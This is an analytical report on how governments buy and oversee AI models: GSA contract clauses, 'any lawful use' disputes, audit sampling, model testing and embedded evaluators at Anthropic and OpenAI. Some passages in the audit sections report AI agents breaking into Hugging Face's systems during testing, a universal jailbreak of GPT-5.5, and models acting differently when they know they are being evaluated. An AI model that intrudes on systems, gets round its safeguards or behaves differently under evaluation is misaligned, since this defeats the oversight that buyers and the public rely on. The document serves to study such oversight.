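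The officer could also write to the developer, which might reply out of goodwill but can decline because it has no contract with the agency. The Comptroller General's right to examine records doesn't help, because it applies to the small firm and the answer is in the developer's files.

The officer can still run old files through the tool and compare the new summaries with the earlier ones. That would show what had changed, but not why, or whether it would happen again. The officer can also demand a correction from the small firm and cancel the contract if it doesn't make one. The firm would then lose a customer because of the developer's decision, while the developer would lose negligible revenue.

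A direct agreement with the developer would close this gap. An agency with one small tool is unlikely to get such an agreement, but the GSA or a large department could negotiate a single one for every product that uses the model. Without a direct agreement, an agency can favour sellers whose contracts with the developer entitle them to explanations. This would take longer and might exclude small firms with good products, so it makes most sense for systems whose errors could do serious harm.

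### What a purchase contract can't reach

Even a direct contract mainly governs what the developer supplies to the government. The developer has usually trained the model before the agency buys it. The agency can ask for documents about the training or pay for an adapted version, but the purchase gives it no general control over how the developer trains models for everyone else.

The purchase also doesn't cover the developer's internal use of unreleased models. Even a contract that requires risk forecasts gives the government no say in how the firm uses those models before releasing them.

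People outside the contract are in an even weaker position, because someone harmed by a model generally can't enforce an agreement between the developer and an agency. Covering these cases requires legislation.

### Can procurement govern surveillance and weapons?

Tillipman argues that contracts, however carefully drafted, are the wrong way to govern surveillance and weapons. She calls the current US approach "regulation by contract". Contract terms are hard to enforce and can easily be rewritten.

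In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days. Under such terms, the government is the first and often the only party to judge whether its use of the model is lawful. A supplier that disagrees can start a dispute, but the remedy usually comes months or years later and is normally money. The supplier can also withdraw the model, but that ends the permitted uses along with the contested one. The government may also prevent the withdrawal. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

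OpenAI says it controls the safety software around its models, including classifiers that monitor their use. Tillipman thinks this control may be the most meaningful protection on offer, because it can stop a use before it happens. But the published terms don't settle what happens if the software blocks a lawful request, and Hegseth's memo directs the Pentagon to use models free of such constraints.

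Agencies can act while legislation is absent, and some already do. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that some cities had added AI-specific criteria to their purchasing. Some also have IT staff vet every software purchase, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*. But free and cheap tools could escape the usual checks because they fell below cost thresholds, and employees said they lacked leverage over vendors. Most of the cities were medium-sized or large, so smaller governments with fewer specialists may do worse. Federal charge-card purchases could also escape the usual checks.

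Tillipman accepts that contract terms can add to existing law. OpenAI generally couldn't sue to defend other people's constitutional rights, but it could claim that the government had breached its agreement with the firm.

The cities' experience supports using procurement to check products, where the agency wants the conditions enforced and can refuse to buy. With surveillance and weapons, the government is the party that needs restraint, and the supplier that must enforce the limits wants to keep its customer. Tillipman's objection is strong in those cases but much weaker against an agency demanding information from a developer. She thinks the government's failure to secure audit rights and transparency for itself is the more consequential problem, and an agency can start to correct that through its choice of purchasing route.

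## Writing conditions into the contract

Once an agency has chosen a purchasing route, it has to write down what the supplier must do, what proof the supplier must provide and what the supplier loses if it fails to provide that proof. Many contracts contain little of this. A study of 3,771 provisions in 215 state contracts found that 5.3 per cent of the provisions were transparency terms. That is about 200 provisions, or fewer than one per contract, so some of the contracts had none. The count doesn't measure how strong the terms were, but an agency that wants information about a model can't rely on the usual contract terms to get it.

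### How a conditional contract works

A conditional contract requires the vendor to meet some duties before the award and others during the work. It also withholds something the vendor wants until there is evidence that the vendor has met those duties.

The agency can ask for the most before it awards the contract, while several bidders are still competing. It can require each bidder to name the models it will use and the firms that will handle the agency's data, and to let the agency try the system on old cases. It can also ask for evidence that the bidder's suppliers have agreed to pass on the information the agency will need. During the contract, the vendor reports changes and faults, keeps records and lets the agency repeat its tests. Repeat tests matter more for AI than for most software because the model the agency tested may not be the one its staff are using a year later.

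A vendor has less reason to keep meeting these duties once it has been paid. So the agency can hold back part of the price, an option year (a further year that the agency may buy on terms set in the original contract), or permission to extend the model to more staff or more sensitive work.

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example buys its tool for summarising medical files under a one-year contract worth an illustrative $10 million, with an option for a second year.

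| Payment | When | Evidence the vendor must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Before staff use the tool on live files | A list of every model and every firm that handles the files; signed agreements with those firms; results on 500 old cases chosen by the agency |
| $4 million | Month 6 | A log of all changes to the model; results of the same 500 cases run again; a trial export of the agency's data that another supplier can load |
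| $4 million | Month 11, before the decision on the option year | An outside evaluator's report; a record of every incident and how the vendor fixed it; an updated list of models and firms |

Each payment should depend on whether the vendor delivers the evidence, whatever the results show. A vendor that would lose $4 million for reporting that its summaries had got worse would have a reason to pick easy tests or report late. The agency can act on bad results when it decides whether to take up the option year. It can also attach a smaller sum to each item, such as $200,000 for the trial export, because officials are unlikely to withhold $4 million over one missing document, and the vendor knows this.

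The conditions have to be in the contract from the start, because an agency that pays late may owe the vendor more. The General Services Administration (GSA) has a standard clause for fixed-price contracts that it funds in instalments. It lets the contractor claim a higher price if its costs rise solely because an instalment was late, according to the text in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*.

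Large developers probably care more about the option year and wider use than about any single payment, since payments this small hardly affect their revenue. In its July 2025 agreements, the Pentagon could have made everything beyond the small initial commitment depend on the risk forecasts it asked for.

Under staged payment, the vendor has to produce the evidence and also bear the interest on money it receives later. If the last $4 million arrives six months later than it otherwise would, and the vendor borrows at 8 per cent a year, the delay costs it $160,000. A frontier developer would hardly notice, but a firm of 200 people might need a loan, so an agency that wants small bidders should make the first payment larger.

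### The GSA's clause 552.239-7001

The GSA has tried to put many of these duties into a single clause for every agency that buys through it. It released a draft of the clause, 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026, revised it on 17 June, and issued the final text on 28 September after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. The clause is a class deviation, so GSA staff must use it even though it hasn't been through formal rulemaking. It has applied to new solicitations since 19 October and lasts until the GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, but the GSA's rules require "appropriate consideration", so the vendor should get something in return.

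The final clause covers large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts, and products built on them. The GSA dropped several of its early demands.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every contract for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into or comes out of it |
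| Licence | Any lawful government purpose, irrevocable during the contract | Narrower; "any lawful purpose" removed | Licence to use the LLM |
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for LLMs from US-incorporated firms | Preference for US systems; disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Data | Government owns inputs, outputs, logs and custom work | Vendor keeps its background data "in its original form" | Vendor also keeps general improvements; metadata and logs no longer count as outputs |
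| Successor models | 30 days to evaluate a major version, 15 for a minor one | Same periods | Best efforts to provide a successor when another firm retires the model |
| Flow-down | Prime contractor answers for every provider | Separate clauses for four types of supplier | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |

#### Scope

The clause now exempts contracts in which the vendor uses an LLM only in its own back office, or in which the LLM is incidental to what the government is buying. A consultancy that drafts a report with Claude is therefore normally exempt, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. In one respect, the final version may cover more than the June draft, which exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the final version expressly covers document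 and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature.

The narrower scope spares many contractors the expense of compliance, though they must check whether the clause applies to each order. It also gives agencies less information, so an agency that wants to list every place where it relies on a model still has to ask its contractors about their internal use.

#### Government data

The government owns what its staff enter and what the model returns. The vendor may not use this material to train or improve models unless the contract authorises it. Tillipman (2026) argues in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that this restriction covers less than many buyers assume. A vendor can learn a great deal without training on any documents, by seeing which tasks staff abandon, which requests the model refuses, or when activity at one agency suddenly surges.

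The June draft protected such records if they contained "government usage context", but didn't define the phrase. The final definition resembles a test Tillipman proposed at a GSA hearing in July, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that either show how the government works or allow a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

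The definition may help less than she hoped. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that metadata and logs, where patterns of use appear, no longer count as outputs. The vendor also classifies its records first, and the agency can't challenge a decision it doesn't know about. An agency could fix this by asking in its order for a written list of the records the vendor treats as its own.

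To comply, a vendor may need separate systems, new controls and new commitments from its suppliers. It also loses material it would normally use to improve its product. This loss is greater for a small firm with few other customers to learn from.

#### Changes, violations and incidents

The first four deadlines below come from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and the last from Will.

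| Event | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | "30 calendar days' prior written notice" |
| Another firm retires the model | "5 business days after the provider's notice" |
| Material violation of the clause | "No later than 72 hours after actual knowledge" |
| Incident affecting government data in an LLM | "Within 72 hours of discovery", then daily updates until resolved; records kept for 90 days |
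| Change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance or truthfulness | "within seven calendar days" |

Thirty days' notice gives an agency time to rerun its tests before a new model arrives. The seven-day notice is less useful because the model may already have got worse by the time the agency hears about the change. The benefits agency, whose summaries began to omit treatment dates, would have had a month's warning if the developer had replaced the model. If the developer had only adjusted a safety filter, the agency might have used the faulty summaries for a week or more. Either notice would also depend on the developer telling the vendor.

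The March draft would have protected agencies better. It required a vendor to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new versions of a model side by side before withdrawing the old one. An agency can still ask for this in its own contract, at least for systems where a mistake could do serious harm.

The main burden on the vendor is slower updating or the expense of running an older version for the government alone. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) warned that small businesses that build on a commercial platform might struggle to keep up with its frequent changes. The GSA did reduce duplicate reporting by letting vendors with an approved federal cloud service send the contracting officer certain security reports they already file elsewhere, though incident-reporting laws can add separate duties.

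#### Flow-down to developers

The June draft set separate duties for four types of supplier (developers, operators, integrators and service providers). The final clause applies to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys or operates the AI and also handles government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had asked for this in his comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

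This is a sensible rule for protecting data, but it can leave out the firm that knows most about the model. A developer that receives an agency's files through its own service counts as a subcontractor. If a cloud company runs the model on its servers and the developer never handles the files, the duties may not extend to the developer. The agency would then have its data protected but be no better able to get an explanation of the model's behaviour. It can fix this by requiring the vendor to get explanations from the developer, whether or not the developer sees the data.

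Such a duty works badly for open-weight models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can use them without a contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the June draft's flow-down duties for these developers unworkable. The GSA's later exception is narrow. Vendors needn't pass on its foreign-control requirements for open-source components or for fully open models, whose code and training data are also public, but the exception doesn't cover models with only public weights.

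A vendor has to reopen its agreements with suppliers to meet the flow-down duties, and a large developer may refuse to negotiate with a small vendor. The clause lets vendors rely on their subcontractors' own statements and on existing audit and certification material. This keeps costs down, but the agency may end up trusting a firm's account of its own conduct.

#### Foreign components

The March draft banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Read literally, the ban could have excluded ordinary open-source software with a foreign author. Under the final clause, vendors are to "maximize" their use of US systems and must disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. The disclosure helps an agency more than a blanket ban would, because it draws attention to changes that might affect the model's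 answers.

Vendors still have to investigate their supply chains. A firm that sells the same model in several countries may also have to work out which of its settings exist because of foreign law.

#### Leaving the supplier

When the contract ends, the vendor must let the agency export its data in open or standard machine-readable formats and must not materially obstruct the move to another service. The March draft went further and banned any proprietary technology that made the government dependent on a vendor. Any frontier developer that keeps its model private would have struggled to promise that.

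The vendor must then delete the government's data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, backups, and the indexes that let the model search an agency's documents. An agency should finish its export and any inquiry into past errors before deletion, which could destroy the records an auditor needs. The contracting officer can order the vendor in writing to keep those records.

Preparing for exit takes the vendor engineering time and makes it easier for the customer to leave. Legal 500 warns that the preparations can become expensive or technically impracticable if the parties leave them until the end. The trial export in month 6 of the model schedule is meant to reveal such problems while the vendor still has $4 million to collect.

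### Australian and European model clauses

Australia and the European Union offer templates that buyers may adapt, while GSA staff must use the agency's clause in covered purchases. The templates differ from the GSA clause mainly in what they cover.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written clauses for suppliers that build an AI system for the government and for suppliers that use AI while providing a service. An Australian department can therefore ask a consultancy about the AI it used to prepare its advice. The GSA's clause normally doesn't cover that kind of use.

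The EU's model contractual clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. High-risk systems are those the EU's AI Act treats as capable of seriously affecting people's health, safety or rights, including many that help decide who receives public benefits. A system that scores benefit claims without an LLM would be covered by the full EU terms but not by the GSA's clause, even though its errors could do more harm than a faulty chat assistant's. Under the full version, the supplier is also expected to help the authority explain individual decisions.

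An American agency could borrow from both by asking contractors about their own use of AI and setting stricter duties for systems that affect people's rights. Vendors would have to investigate the tools their staff use every day and document high-risk systems more thoroughly. The EU's AI Act will already require much of that documentation from firms that also sell such systems in Europe.

### Checking a model or directing its answers

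The conditions above mostly let the government see what it has bought and check whether it works. The final clause also requires the vendor to offer "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and for tracing what the system did. If a model searches documents or completes a task in several steps, the agency must be able to see a summary of the recorded steps. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this requirement doesn't cover the model's internal reasoning. The vendor pays for logging and an interface but can still decide how its model should behave.

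A different kind of condition lets the state direct a model's output. The GSA's "unbiased AI principles" were the clearest example. They came from a 2025 executive order on AI in the federal government that called for truthful, ideologically neutral models. When the GSA made Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT available to all agencies in August 2025, one of its commissioners, Josh Gruenbaum, said the agency was looking for "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

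The March draft asked vendors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their models neutral and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A vendor that lost its contract for failing to meet the principles would have had to pay the reasonable costs of removing its system. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June draft dropped the reference to diversity but was stricter overall. It prohibited vendors from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or instructions to the model.

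The final clause drops the demand for neutrality. Vendors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. This is a better standard for a contract. An agency can check an answer about a tax deadline against the law, but somebody has to decide what counts as a neutral answer about immigration, and under a government contract that person may be a political appointee. An agency can run some tests of neutrality, such as asking the same question about politicians from two parties, but these only show whether the model treats the two alike.

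The government can still pressure vendors through its testing rights. It may assess the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. An agency needs to be able to stop using a dangerous model immediately, but the newer wording also lets it suspend one that is neither dangerous nor faulty. A vendor might therefore adjust its model to please officials without being ordered to.

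Agencies can limit that risk by telling vendors what they test for and what result counts as a failure. They can keep the test questions secret, as the March draft allowed, so that vendors don't train their models to pass.

The vendor has to plan for an interruption it may not have caused. The March draft had no cap on what the vendor must pay towards removing the system if the government terminates the contract because the vendor is at fault. The final clause caps this payment at 25 per cent of the affected order, which would be $1 million on a $4 million order.

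### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared a week after Hegseth ordered his department to stop using Anthropic's products. It would have given civilian agencies much of what the Pentagon had demanded. One term gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and another stated that the system "must not refuse" to produce an output because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

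The licence alone would have stopped a vendor from complaining about a lawful use, but the model could still have refused the task. The ban on refusals was meant to prevent that. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to, because of instructions sent with each request, or because a separate filter blocks the exchange. The draft didn't require vendors to retrain their models or alter the weights, so the ban would mainly have affected instructions and filters, leaving a large gap for refusals that come from training.

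The GSA removed the "any lawful purpose" licence in June, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. It also appears to have dropped the ban on refusals, since neither Legal 500 nor MeriTalk mentions one in describing the final clause. The Pentagon still has a policy of seeking "any lawful use" terms.

There is a case for letting the state decide how it uses AI. Voters can remove a government that misuses it, but not a developer's executives. Congress and the courts already limit what agencies may do, and a company's usage policy adds rules that no elected official has approved. A military commander also needs to know before an operation whether the model will do the work. These are good arguments, but they depend on somebody outside the agency being able to check whether a use is lawful, which is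 often impossible for classified work.

Developers reply that they know their models' weaknesses and that the law has gaps. Anthropic, for example, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't kept up with AI's ability to combine data about Americans. A developer is well placed to judge its model's reliability, and an agency can ask for the test results and review the limit when a better model arrives. But how much surveillance a country should permit is a political judgement. A company may refuse work it objects to, but its expertise in AI gives it no special authority to make that judgement.

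Much of the state's worry is that a supplier will add limits on use partway through a contract. Under the GSA's standard commercial terms, a supplier needs the government's agreement to tighten its usage policy after the award in a way that changes the government's rights. The supplier must also keep working during a dispute, as under other FAR contracts. An agency buying on these terms can therefore accept limits it knows about in advance, instead of banning them all, with less risk that the supplier will add more later.

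OpenAI tried to satisfy both sides in its agreement with the Pentagon. The published terms allow the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bar them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because that limit depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, the Pentagon could loosen it without OpenAI's consent. The surveillance term that OpenAI added in March 2026 is firmer, because the Pentagon can't change it alone.

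OpenAI's control of the safety software around its models adds some protection, but the agreement gives the public few ways to find out whether either side keeps to it.

A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" may have to answer to its staff and other customers for work it can't discuss and may never see. If it insists on limits instead, it may lose the contract, as Anthropic did, and have to challenge retaliation in court.

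## Securing audit rights and choosing the auditor

Most of the evidence a contract calls for comes from the vendor, and the GSA's clause lets vendors rely on their subcontractors' own statements. An agency that wants to check what it is told needs an audit right. It also has to decide what it wants audited, because it can easily buy one kind of audit believing it has bought another. An "audit" can mean checking that the vendor has kept to the contract, testing the model, or reviewing how the developer manages safety and security internally.

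| | Contract check | Model test | Practices review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the vendor do what it promised? | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Does the developer manage risks as it claims? |
| Access needed | Session logs, contract and subcontractor records | Queries; for harder questions, a version without safeguards, the model's hidden reasoning or its weights | Internal documents, training and incident records, staff interviews |
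| Can establish | Breaches that left a record | That a flaw or a dangerous ability exists | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims |
| Can't establish | Whether the model is safe | That no flaw exists | That nobody hid anything, with the access available today |

### Checking the contract by sampling

An auditor checking whether a vendor has followed its contract needs session logs, a list of every firm that received the agency's data, and the vendor's agreements with those firms. Federal contracts give agencies little access to these records by default, so the agency has to list them in the audit clause and state how long the vendor must keep them.

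The logs usually contain more sessions than anyone can read, so the auditor reads a random sample. Suppose the benefits agency's vendor has promised to send medical files only to one approved model, but in 2 per cent of sessions it sends them to another. Each randomly chosen session has a 98 per cent chance of complying, so the chance that all 150 sessions in a sample comply is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. The sample therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one breach. If *p* is the share of sessions in breach and *n* the number sampled, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

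| Share of sessions in breach | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 150 | 25 hours |
| 1% | about 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 500 hours |

To be fairly confident of finding at least one breach, an auditor needs a sample size of roughly three divided by the breach rate. If the breach rate is 0.1 per cent, an auditor who reads 150 sessions would find a breach only about 14 per cent of the time. So if the auditor reads 150 sessions and finds nothing, the agency can be fairly confident only that the breach rate is below 2 per cent. At 100,000 sessions a month, there could still be almost 2,000 breaches.

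An auditor who knows where breaches are likely can read far fewer sessions. Suppose those 100,000 sessions include 100 breaches, all from one office that ran 5,000 sessions. The breach rate is 0.1 per cent overall but 2 per cent in that office, where a sample of 150 sessions is enough. The auditor can therefore take a separate sample from the sessions most likely to contain a breach, such as those run while the approved model was out of service and the vendor had a reason to use a substitute.

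This arithmetic assumes that the auditor draws the sample, that the logs are complete, and that reviewers recognise every breach. An agency can check whether the logs are complete by comparing the vendor's session count with the traffic on the agency's own network. If reviewers miss half the breaches, the agency needs to sample twice as many sessions.

An AI model could read all the logs, but people would have to catch its mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. They had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers",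 according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An agency can use AI to pick out suspicious sessions, and have people read those along with a random sample of the rest.

Logs also don't record what happens outside the system that made them. To find out whether a developer trained a model on the agency's files, an auditor would need the developer's training records, and a contract with a small reseller doesn't give the auditor access to them.

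### Testing the model

The simplest tests require only the ability to send queries, which every customer has. The benefits agency can rerun its 500 old cases at any time to check whether the summaries still include treatment dates. Such tests are cheap and need nobody's permission, and they may be enough for an ordinary office tool.

Queries reveal less about dangerous abilities. If a tester asks for help with a cyberattack and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. The tester can find that out by using a version without safeguards. This matters because anyone who gets round the safeguards can use whatever abilities the model has.

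Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers usually don't show customers the full reasoning. Testers who can read it may notice that a model reached a good answer for a bad reason. Testers with access to the weights can also study the calculations inside the model, or retrain it to see what behaviour appears. The weights are a target for theft, so a developer has good reason to keep such work on its own premises.

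No matter how much access an auditor has, testing can reveal flaws but cannot prove that there are none. Models may also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. A good laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence about daily use than it appears.

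Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit results can also become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A buyer can apply this by timing its tests to the notice it receives of a new model. The 30 days' notice in the GSA's clause is probably too short for a full safety evaluation.

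### Reviewing the developer's practices

A practices review looks at the company as well as its products. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing models in isolation isn't enough, because risk also comes from a developer's hardware and decision-making, and a model can do harm inside the company without being released. A practices review is the only kind of audit that examines the developer's internal use of unreleased models, which a purchase contract doesn't cover.

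METR's reviews of Anthropic show what such an audit requires. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a later report. METR could therefore check claims that outside readers had to take on trust.

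It still relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to hand over. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how well they avoid this reliance, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest level matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They want leading developers to move soon to the next level, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

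Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get some of the auditing work. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. Their account of what audits can't yet do is more convincing because it counts against the service they propose.

They want governments to require audits when buying AI, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence. It would be wasteful for every agency to commission its own review of the same developer. It makes more sense for each agency to check its own contracts and run its own cases, while a government body tests for dangerous abilities and a single review of the developer's practices serves all its public-sector customers.

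### Government testing agreements

The United States and Britain already have such testing bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The arrangements are voluntary, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* makes clear.

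Developers have their own reasons to take part. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of receiving the report. A free test by skilled specialists helped OpenAI improve its product, so oversight didn't conflict with innovation in this case.

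A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the weakness of relying on AI firms' goodwill. In six hours, UK AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that would have let users reach the model's dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem, and that external testing confirmed that the version it released blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe. That slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI did use outside testers, though as part of its own campaign.

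A voluntary agreement doesn't entitle a testing body to delay a release, but a government customer can at least delay its own use. Its contract could bar staff from using a model on live work until a government tester has tried the exact configuration they will receive. If the test takes two weeks, the agency gets the model two weeks after everyone else. That delay would be hard to justify for a tool that drafts letters, but worth accepting for a system that defends government networks.

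The agency should also ask for the test results. The testing agreements are between the testing body and the developer, so the agency shouldn't assume it may read a confidential report. But it can make the developer's consent to sharing the report a condition of purchase.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who sees a model for a few days before release learns little about how the developer trained it or what staff were worried about. Embedded evaluators are meant to learn more by working inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

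Anthropic had evaluators in place by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. Other evaluators get less access; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

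OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, have described their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
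|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, in place by 15 October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour; approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected evaluations |
| Publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR may challenge in public | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

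METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Rules about staff interviews may matter more than the list of files an auditor can see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter an employee with a serious worry. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney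 Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in the same report that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

OpenAI's replies are fair for a first pilot, but the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Most of what OpenAI has agreed to is therefore model testing with unusually good access. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to a review of the company's practices.

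Neither arrangement gives a government customer any rights. Evaluators can warn and publish, but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, they can't stop anything. A government that buys from the developer can get more by asking for the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a complete version will exist. Sending a copy to a named government official under a duty of confidence would be a small burden on OpenAI.

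### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. The best evidence on how this affects an audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Certain plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

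The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

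Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives affected reporting even when the auditor stayed the same.

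The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also concerned something a technician can remeasure and compare with a legal limit, so repeat checks should carry over well to contract checks and model tests. For example, a second evaluator could rerun a tenth of the first evaluator's tests without seeing the original results. Repeat checks carry over less well to practices reviews, where two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a company takes enough care.

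Payment is a smaller problem for some AI evaluators than it was in Gujarat. METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But developers give METR access to their models and tokens to cover its use of them. An evaluator can't do its work without access, so a developer can influence it by threatening to withhold access next time, even if donors fund the evaluator.

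Other relationships are closer to those in Gujarat. Anthropic will pay for embedded work by Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. In an open letter cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A government shouldn't accept Faculty's findings as its only evidence, although these ties don't prove that the findings will be lenient.

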